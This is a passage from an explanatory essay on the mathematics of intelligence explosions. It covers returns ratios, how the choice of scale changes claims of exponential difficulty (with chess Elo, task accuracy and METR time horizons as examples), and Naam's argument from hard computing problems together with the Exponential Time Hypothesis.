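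Jones's growth equation gives the same ratio with duplicated work included. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces the number of researchers with C·A, where C is the computing power devoted to AI research. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives dI/dt, as before:

dI/dt = δ · C^λ · e^((λ−β)I)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with b = λ and a = β. The ratio b/a is therefore λ/β, which is how Chan and colleagues define r. An explosion requires λ to be greater than β.

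This agrees with the definition of r in terms of cumulative effort. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research after subtracting duplicated work. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, a doubling of cumulative effort multiplies the total without duplicated work by 2^λ. A^β then grows by about the same factor, so A doubles λ/β times.

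With λ = 1, Jones's β of about 0.2 for Moore's law corresponds to r = 5, and his β of about 3 for the US economy corresponds to r = ⅓. If AI systems did all the research, progress would accelerate if AI software got harder to improve at the Moore's law rate, but slow down if it got harder at the rate for the whole economy. So even if researchers found that AI research faces exponential difficulty, they would still need to measure the rate to know whether progress would accelerate.

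The returns ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. The acceleration depends on λ − β, which Li and colleagues also write as β(r − 1). Suppose the returns ratio r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If β is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the singularity comes after two years. If β is 0.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last, and the singularity comes after almost 15 years. A society would have far more time to respond to the slower explosion.

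### Difficulty that grows faster than exponentially

No software can improve forever on a fixed set of chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. Forethought expects r to be zero at the limit, where further research would achieve nothing. Equivalently, the proportional growth rate of difficulty, h, must eventually rise above b.

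At any level of intelligence, progress speeds up if h is below b and slows down if h is above b. If difficulty grows faster than exponentially and h rises without limit, h eventually exceeds any constant b, so progress eventually slows down for any exponential capacity. But h may start well below b, in which case progress speeds up until h reaches b.

For example, suppose research capacity at step n is 2ⁿ, so it doubles with every step, and the step requires 2^(n²/10) units of work. The step then takes 2^(n²/10 − n) units of time.

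| Step, n | Cost | Research capacity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 15 | 5.9 million | 32,768 | 181 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |

The steps get shorter until step 5, which takes less than a fifth as long as the first. They then get longer. Step 10 takes as long as the first, and step 20 takes more than a million times as long.

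The acceleration is temporary, but capacity still grows 1,024-fold in the first ten steps (n = 0 to n = 9), which take 3.75 units of time. Ten doublings take almost exactly as long in the singular column of the earlier step example, where difficulty rises 1.5-fold per step. The process with faster-than-exponential difficulty reaches five doublings sooner, in 2.3 units of time rather than 3.1.

If the first step takes two months, both processes complete ten doublings in about seven and a half months. The next five doublings take about ten days with exponential difficulty, but 12 years with faster-than-exponential difficulty.

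Someone who knew only how long the first ten doublings took in total couldn't predict which would happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. It recommends also looking at how the returns are changing, which would help here because the doublings start to take longer after n = 5.

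A burst can also be much larger than 1,024-fold. If the difficulty of step n were 2^(n²/30) instead of 2^(n²/10), the steps wouldn't return to their original length until n = 30, when capacity would have grown about a billionfold. A slowdown that late would offer little reassurance to anyone worried about the growth before it.

There may also be no burst. In Burtsev's illustration, h starts at 2 and rises to 4 halfway to the limit. Progress slows down from the beginning if b is 1, but speeds up until the halfway point if b is 4. Which of these happens depends on how steeply difficulty is already rising when AI systems take over the research, so the existence of a limit doesn't determine it.

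### The exact condition for singular growth

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a test that also works when growth isn't a simple power or exponential. Let technology grow at a speed that depends only on its current level:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time, so the total time from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if f is positive at every level from A₀ upwards and this integral is finite. If the integral is infinite, technology may still grow without limit, but it remains finite at every date. If f falls to zero at some level, technology can't grow past that level.

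The test carries over to difficulty and capacity. One unit of intelligence takes about D/P units of time, so intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date if

∫ D(I)/P(I) dI, from the starting level to infinity

converges. For this to happen, research capacity must not only outgrow difficulty but do so quickly enough. The table compares several speeds of growth on both scales, with log standing for the natural logarithm.

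| dA/dt | dI/dt, or P/D, with I = ln A | Growth of A | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Exponential | No |
| A log A | I | Double exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | I² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A^1.001 | e^(0.001·I) | Hyperbolic | Yes |

The test shows why A log A gives growth that is super-exponential but not singular. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so reaching infinity takes forever. The solution is

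A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If A starts at 10, it grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, squaring every 0.69 units of time. Intelligence, measured as the logarithm of A, doubles each time.

The paper suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from. If there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already thought this form more plausible than singular growth, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

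The example is fragile because it leaves out rising difficulty. With even mild exponential difficulty, the speed would be A^(1−β) log A for some small positive β. Growth would eventually be slower than exponential, because the extra logarithm can't make up for the lost power of A. Difficulty and capacity would produce exactly A log A only if capacity exceeded difficulty by a factor proportional to I at every level. The paper calls the range of such cases narrow in continuous models. That range becomes much wider once the model includes a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth.

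The test concerns only long-run behavior, so an explosion may still take a very long time. If difficulty rises as the cube of intelligence and capacity grows by about 1% per unit of intelligence, with both close to 1 at the start, growth is singular. But progress slows until intelligence reaches 300, when capacity starts growing faster than difficulty in percentage terms. By then, progress has fallen to less than a millionth of its original speed. If time is measured in years, intelligence reaches infinity after about 600 million years.

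## How the choice of scale changes the answer

Intelligence has no agreed unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes this problem from the lack of an agreed definition. Even if everyone ranked all AI systems in the same order, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart the systems are.

Suppose researchers build four systems, each better than the last. The step to the second takes one researcher-year, the step to the third takes two and the step to the fourth takes four. We could score the systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 2, 4 and 8, since both sets of scores fit the ranking. With the first set, each unit of improvement takes twice as much work as the one before, so difficulty is exponential. With the second, every unit takes one researcher-year, so difficulty is constant.

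### Converting difficulty between scales

Let J be a relabelling of I, meaning another scale that rises smoothly with I and puts systems in the same order. Changing the scale doesn't change the work needed to get from one system to another, only the number of units that work is spread over. Difficulty therefore converts as

D_J = D_I × dI/dJ

The last term is the number of units of I in one unit of J. If a unit of J covers only half a unit of I, it takes half as much work as a full unit of I.

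Take exponential difficulty, D_I = e^(aI), with I = ln A. On the scale of A itself, dI/dA is 1/A and e^(aI) is Aᵃ, so

D_A = Aᵃ × 1/A = A^(a−1)

The exponential has become a power law. The table shows this for the first four doublings of A, which add 1, 2, 4 and 8 units.

| Each doubling takes | Work per doubling | Work per unit of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much work as the last | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 |
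| 2 times as much | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 times as much | 1, 3, 9, 27 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 |

In the top row, AI gets exponentially harder to improve if you measure progress in doublings, but easier if you measure it in units. Moore's law is a real example. With Jones's β of about 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last, while the research needed to add one unit of A falls by about 43% every time A doubles.

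Difficulty is always constant on some scale. If intelligence is measured by J, the total research effort so far, each unit of J takes one unit of effort by definition. Choosing this scale doesn't make an explosion any more or less likely, because the outcome then depends on how much research capacity each unit of past effort has produced. A claim of exponential difficulty therefore needs a named scale and a statement of how research capacity grows on it. "Intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve" leaves out both. A complete version would be "Each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and doubles research capacity."

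### The dispute over chess ratings

Chess has an official scale, the Elo rating, and a long record of progress by computers. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in their games. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He thought it very plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a speed proportional to its own logarithm, its level after time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

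Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that, among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. If effort is measured by computing power, each point requires about 1% more effort than the last, so difficulty grows exponentially.

But Elo is itself a logarithm. It comes from a model that gives each player a strength, so that players with strengths of 3 and 1 should share the points three to one. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the relationship as

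Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

A gain of 242 points, which comes with each tenfold increase in computing power, therefore multiplies strength by about four. The conversion rule thus gives a power law. Each time strength doubles, the next unit of strength requires about 57% more computing power. The same chess data fit both an exponential and a power law, although Thompson and colleagues contrast their exponential finding with the power laws that economists usually assume. Ord objects on the same grounds to claims that chess programs have improved only linearly, arguing that the improvement could equally be called exponential.

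Whether improvement gets harder or easier can even depend on the scale. Neumann and Gros trained programs to play the board games Connect Four and Pentago, and found that playing strength grew as computing power raised to an exponent of 0.55. They calculate that earlier results for the game Hex, on small boards, correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. So in Hex, the computing power needed rose exponentially with Elo rating, even though each further unit of strength took less computing power than the last.

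Felten answered his critics in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, and said the question is which measure is most natural. For chess he chose Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for comparing players, but they only weakly support using it to predict an intelligence explosion, since the officials did not need to measure how much a player's skill would help in designing a better player.

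One commenter objected that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images.

The T log T calculation also depends on the scale. It assumes that each unit of design performance adds a fixed amount to intelligence. But some discoveries have a multiplicative effect, such as one that makes software 10% more efficient. If each unit of design performance multiplied intelligence by a fixed factor, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to I log I, which gives doubly exponential growth. In both versions, an exponential increase in intelligence brings only a linear increase in design performance.

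Felten's other argument is that chess has a ceiling, and it is stronger because it holds for both Elo and strength. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and a game lasts 50 moves. The player then makes about one mistake every two games, and should score at least 25% against a perfect opponent. A score of 25% corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points, so perfect play can't be much further away than that. Felten cited research that put perfect play at around 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. Neumann and Gros could observe such a ceiling directly in Connect Four, because a computer can work out perfect play in that game. Elo ratings rose steadily with the size of the program and levelled off only as the programs approached perfect play.

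### Accuracy and the length of a task

DragonGod's argument that equal cuts in the error rate bring shrinking rewards has the same problem. In another version, each step halves the error rate, so accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, and the gain in percentage points halves each time. DragonGod also noticed that the gains grow if each step instead doubles the accuracy, from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25% and 50%. The reply that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy allows a chain of reasoning ten times as long uses yet another scale, the number of steps a system can get right in a row.

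Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula behind this reply. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the longest task it can complete with probability s has

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. The table uses a success rate of one half.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps, H |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 1 |
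| 75% | 25 | 2.4 |
| 87.5% | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| 93.75% | 6.25 | 10.7 |

Each gain in accuracy is half the previous one, but the task length, H, roughly doubles each time. H is 69 at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during the task and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption fails for real language models. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Most of the models got the first step right every time, so under the formula they would keep getting steps right indefinitely. But even the best model in this experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Accuracy on a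 single step can therefore be a poor guide to the length of task a system can handle.

Which scale matters depends on the use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who work with AI. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants each piece to be right more often, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. The paper estimates that, under one well-known scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computing power for training. If the AI is already 99% accurate, this raises accuracy by half a percentage point for the first engineer, but it lets the second hand over tasks twice as long.

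### What stays the same on every scale

A new scale changes the size of the units but not when anything happens. A small step dI takes D_I × dI / P units of time, where P is the research capacity of the AI systems at that point. By the conversion rule, D_J × dJ equals D_I × dI, and P is the same on every scale. The time between two particular systems is therefore also the same, even if the number of units between them differs.

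The same reasoning explains which kinds of growth don't depend on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If growth is singular on one, it is singular on the other and reaches infinity on the same date. In Solomonoff's toy model, computer speeds keep doubling and reach infinity at year 4. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling adds only one unit, but the doublings happen on the same dates, so the series still reaches infinity at year 4.

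A measure can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm does not. In the example of growth by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, the logarithm grows roughly as the square of time, which is only polynomial. A claim of super-exponential growth, like a claim of exponential difficulty, therefore holds only for the scale used. Singular growth appears in both a measure and its logarithm, so people looking for it can use either. This has limited practical use, since singular growth continues all the way to infinity and any real process will stop sooner.

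It also fails when one measure has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Ord's example compares mean time between failures (how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake) with reliability (the percentage of tasks it gets right). Suppose a system makes mistakes on 4% of tasks, and this falls by one percentage point a year. Over four years, its reliability rises from 96% to 100%, while the average number of tasks per failure goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. This is hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity on a finite date, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

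Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for a singularity that exists only because of how people measure the system. The best-known example is at the edge of a black hole, where the original equations gave an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates.

### METR's time horizon

A popular measure of AI progress has the same weakness. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their organisation, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, times skilled people on most of the tasks, fits a curve to show how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%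 (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the AI is usually several times faster.

Ord warns that the time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because it would succeed at least half the time however long the task. The horizon could therefore reach infinity on a finite date even if AI had only caught up with people by then. Ord adds that AI might not even have caught up, because the tasks don't test abilities such as creativity or continual learning, and that other systems might still solve much harder problems with less computing power.

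*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an online essay, doubts that time horizons capture what matters in people either. Its author couldn't think of any sense in which the time horizon of Isaac Newton's mind, or James Watt's, would explain why they were so productive. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to measure research ability, because a few exceptional people may matter a great deal in research.

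Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty here means how hard the tasks are for AI systems to complete, not how much research it takes to improve the systems. Still, the result shows that a steady doubling time needn't mean steady progress in the underlying ability.

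The measurements are also rough. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and its chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Some forecasts nevertheless use growth in time horizons as an input.

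### Research output as a scale

The ability most relevant to an intelligence explosion is AI research, so one could measure intelligence by how much research a system can do. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes such a scale, which measures the efficiency of AI systems by the hours of human-equivalent research they produce from a given amount of computation. This efficiency is the same quantity as the technology level A, so only difficulty remains to be measured.

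When difficulty grows exponentially, progress speeds up if the work per unit of research output falls with each doubling of output. In the conversion table, the work per unit falls only in the top row, even though each doubling there is harder than the one before.

The scale works only if research output means performance on a fixed set of problems. If it meant progress per year, it would fall whenever the remaining problems got harder, so it would reflect difficulty as well as capacity. But a fixed set limits how much improvement the scale can measure, because a system that solves every problem can't raise its score.

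METR notes that doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work it automates. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix. To calculate from time horizons how much AI speeds up research, one would also need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the rest of the work themselves.

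In chess, which gives a simpler test, Epoch AI converted improvements in the program Stockfish from Elo points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain. This replaced an arbitrary rating with a measure of efficiency and gave a returns ratio of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a related method, which would fix a level of play and measure how much computing power a program needs to reach it. But the measured rate of progress would then depend on the level chosen, so even efficiency doesn't give a single scale.

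Research output could also grow faster than other abilities improve. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited effective compute, a system trained this way might stop improving at tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically.

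## Arguments from hard computing problems and from human evolution

Nobody has measured how hard it is to improve an AI system that is already far better than people at AI research. Some writers have therefore argued from two subjects they understand better, hard computing problems and evolution. For many computing problems, the time required by the best known methods grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and designing a mind might be similar. Evolution has produced a long series of increasingly intelligent animals, and the evolutionary record might show whether each step was harder than the last.

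### Naam's model

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that an AI able to improve itself would soon slow down, because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. One of his examples was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but exact solutions are still out of reach for systems with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and even the fastest of these take four times as long when the system doubles in size.

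By analogy, Naam supposed that designing a mind gets harder as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then build a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI. In an earlier version of the post, Naam wrote that the AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, because he had divided by the square root of two instead of multiplying by it.

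He described the model more fully in a second post, which the essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The model defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and assumes that a mind of level 1 can build a mind of level 2. If difficulty grows as the square of the level, a mind of level 2 is four times as hard to build as a mind of level 1.

Naam's figures follow if a mind's research effort is proportional to its level. A mind of level 2 costs 2² = 4 units of effort, and a mind of level 1 can build it, so a mind of level x supplies 4x units. With that effort it can build a mind of level y, where

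y² = 4x, so y = 2√x

The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and approaches 4. The first two gains after level 2 are 41% and 19%, as in Naam's first post, and the limit is twice the level of the first AI.

With exponential difficulty, a mind of level y costs eʸ units. A mind of level 1 must supply e² units to build level 2, so a mind of level x supplies e²x, and

eʸ = e²x, so y = 2 + ln x

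This sequence runs 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10, 3.13 and levels off near 3.15. Naam thought it "not at all unlikely" that improving intelligence is exponentially difficult. One of his examples was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The time needed to find the exact answer grows exponentially with the number of cities, as does the time needed to simulate a quantum system as the system gets larger.

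Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway, but his model can also produce very high limits. If the difficulty of building a mind grows as its level to the power p, the sequence approaches 2^(p/(p−1)). This limit is 2.83 for cubed difficulty, 4 for squared difficulty, 8 when p is 1.5 and 2,048 when p is 1.1. AI that levelled off at 2,048 times the research ability of its makers would still change the world, even though its progress would have converged as Naam claimed.

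### Why the sequence stops

The sequence stops because every AI gets the same amount of time and hardware and has to start from nothing. An AI at level 4 uses all 16 of its units to build another level 4 mind. Gwern points out that it could instead copy itself with little effort and use the 16 units to improve the copy.

Suppose instead that each AI adds its effort to its predecessors' total. In the squared version, the first AI is at level 2, which took 4 units of effort to reach. It adds 8 more, bringing the total to 12, enough to reach level √12 ≈ 3.46. The table compares the two assumptions.

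| AI | Squared cost, fresh start | Squared cost, effort accumulates | Exponential cost, fresh start | Exponential cost, effort accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2.83 | 3.46 | 2.69 | 3.10 |
| 3rd | 3.36 | 5.08 | 2.99 | 3.81 |
| 4th | 3.67 | 6.80 | 3.10 | 4.29 |
| 5th | 3.83 | 8.57 | 3.13 | 4.65 |
| Limit | 4 | None | 3.15 | None |

If difficulty grows quadratically, the gain per generation now approaches two levels, so growth is roughly linear. If it grows exponentially, the gains keep shrinking but their total has no upper limit, and the AI would be at about level 8.6 after another hundred generations.

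Naam measures difficulty as the total work needed to build a mind of intelligence I, so D(I) is the derivative of his measure. If the total work is I², then D = 2I and intelligence grows linearly, as in Benthall's second case. If it is eᴵ, then D = eᴵ and intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of time. Naam was right that neither case is explosive, but intelligence keeps growing in both, so he was wrong that progress halts.

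In practice, a developer who trains a new model from scratch has to pay for the computing again but can still use every algorithm that earlier research discovered. Naam's fresh start fits the cost of computing better than the cost of discovering algorithms.

His choice of scale also makes his exponential case more extreme than it sounds. He measures intelligence by research ability, so his levels correspond to the technology level A, not to its logarithm. If total effort grows as the square of his levels, it grows exponentially on the logarithmic scale I = ln A, as e^(2I), with a returns ratio of ½. In his exponential case, effort grows faster than exponentially on that scale, since each doubling of research ability squares the total effort required. Economists who find that ideas get exponentially harder to find are making a much weaker claim.

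Naam also cited Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors that then help to design the next ones. This has helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time has stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking. However, this loop was only partly automated. Intel's engineers did much of the work, and better chips did not increase their number or speed them up, so the example is weaker evidence about a fully automated loop.

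The novelist William Hertling agreed with Naam that AI wouldn't improve itself within days or weeks. He added that if an AI needs 10,000 computers to run, it can't test many versions of itself at once. Testing 1,000 ideas one after another, with 12 hours of training and checks for each, would take 1.4 years.

But Hertling expected a slower takeoff through cheaper hardware, which would need no improvement in the AI's design. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. At that point, 10,000 computers could run 10,000 copies, or one copy up to 10,000 times as fast. The calculation in Naam's second post doesn't contradict this, because it left out general hardware improvement over time.

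### Do hard problems limit AI?

Naam's analogy is part of a wider argument that hard computing problems limit any intelligence. Keith Adams restated this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), shortly before AI began to settle major questions in this field. Adams argued that computational hardness has a technical definition while "intelligence" does not, and that hard problems would limit a superintelligent machine much as they limit people.

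The travelling salesman problem, in its yes-or-no version (is there a route shorter than a given length?), is one of thousands of NP-complete problems. A computer can check a proposed answer to any of them efficiently, in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the answers, but an efficient method for one of these problems would give an efficient method for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, where P equals NP means that it does.

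Gwern's main reply is that these results usually concern a method that guarantees the exact best answer in the worst case. Real problems are often easier. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, although a method whose time doubled with every city would need more steps than any computer could perform. By 2007, others had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Go is also extremely hard in the worst case, and AI plays it far better than people do. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a similar point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, where he writes that P could differ from NP even though practical methods and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

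Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to approximate. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) had used vertex cover to illustrate what such assumptions imply. The task is to choose as few junctions in a road network as possible so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. A simple method never chooses more than twice as many as necessary. With the conjecture proved, no efficient method can guarantee to beat that factor of two by any fixed margin, unless P equals NP. But this too limits only what a method can guarantee for every network, and a good method may do much better on most of them.

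Gwern also notes that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. This reply works much better for some problems than for others. Suppose one system is a thousand times as fast as another. If the time needed grows as the square of the problem's size, the faster system can handle a problem about 32 times as large in the same time. If the time doubles with every added city, it can handle only about ten more cities.

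More resources can help in the same way. Naam's limit depends on a fixed amount of computation per generation, and Gwern argues that a capable AI would acquire more. If each unit of intelligence takes twice as much computation as the last, a billionfold increase in computation allows about 30 further units. Exponential difficulty means those units take a lot of computation, but it doesn't by itself show that 30 units would be a small gain.

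Another reply is that small advantages can have large effects. By the standard formula for chess ratings, the program Komodo should have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and had about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Small advantages also compound over a series of decisions, and software with an advantage can run as many copies. Gwern adds that Good's argument never required intelligence to grow forever, since improvement could stop at a finite level and still leave people far behind.

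These replies defeat the claim that hard computing problems would keep AI close to human ability. They don't show that D(I) rises slowly, since they mostly concern what an AI could do once it exists. Naam's analogy also compares two different kinds of difficulty. The difficulty of the travelling salesman problem is how an algorithm's running time grows with the number of cities, while D(I) is the research effort needed as AI improves. For the analogy to support a claim about D(I), Naam would need to say what corresponds to the number of cities in designing a mind, and why it should grow in step with intelligence.

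### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, the case that some NP-complete problems need exponential time rested mostly on a conjecture about 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false variables to have the value specified for it. The question is whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, so checking them all takes exponential time.

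Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It holds that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If so, better algorithms could lower the exponent, but running time would still grow exponentially with n.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved this false. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

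2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n)))

multiplied by a power of the length of the problem. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n the running time falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found its core on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs that a computer can check. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that a simpler proof had appeared.

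In the terms used for D(I), the worst-case difficulty of 3-SAT grows more slowly than exponentially. The percentage that each further variable adds to the running time falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. In OpenAI's formula, the exponent per variable roughly halves as the number of variables rises from a million to 10¹⁰⁰.

This removes the main theoretical support for Naam's claim that many important problems are exponentially hard. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends in a social network, must also take exponential time. Those results all assumed the hypothesis was true, so their conclusions now need a new argument, though Fortnow points out that they may still be correct.

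Most of the practical difficulty remains after the refutation. It doesn't give a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, Naam's example, which still takes roughly 2ⁿ time for n cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Even for 3-SAT, OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use.

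P versus NP also remains open. Fortnow firmly believes that P and NP differ, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Even a proof would not establish Naam's exponential. It would show that 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem take longer than any fixed power of their size, but some growth rates lie between powers and exponentials. A running time of 2^√n, for instance, eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but its percentage growth falls towards zero as n increases.

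The episode also shows that the best known method can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is. For 27 years 3-SAT seemed to need exponential time because every known algorithm did. Someone who infers the shape of D(I) from how hard AI research has been with known methods could be wrong in the same way.

### Returns to thinking harder

In a forum post, Oliver Sourbut approached exponential difficulty differently, by asking how much an agent gains from thinking longer about what to do next if it can't collect new data. A plan made in five minutes is usually much better than one made in a second, but a plan made in a century may be barely better than one made in a year. He looked for conditions under which the quality of the plan grows only as the logarithm of the amount of thinking.

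The simplest strategy is to generate many proposals and choose the best. Let X be the quality of a single proposal, M the quality of the best of n, and E the average over many attempts. For any positive t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ n·E[e^(tX)]

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards (Jensen's inequality), and the right-hand one because the largest of n positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives

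E[M] ≤ (ln n + ln E[e^(tX)])/t

The average quality of the best of n proposals grows no faster than the logarithm of n, provided that E[e^(tX)] is finite for some positive t, where X is the quality of a single proposal. If X is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives a tighter limit of σ√(2 ln n). On average, the best of 10 proposals is then 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 and the best of 10,000 is 3.85.

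Reaching a quality of q standard deviations therefore takes roughly e^(q²/2) proposals. That is faster-than-exponential difficulty.

Sourbut found similar patterns elsewhere. In a search through possible plans, every step multiplies the number of plans by the number of options. If an agent considers 30 options at each step, it can look four steps ahead by examining 810,000 plans. If good judgment narrows the options to three, it can look 12 steps ahead by examining about 530,000 plans, but each further step still triples the work. Forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather is also exponentially hard, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially with time. And the number of ways to combine known ideas rises exponentially with the number of ideas in each combination.

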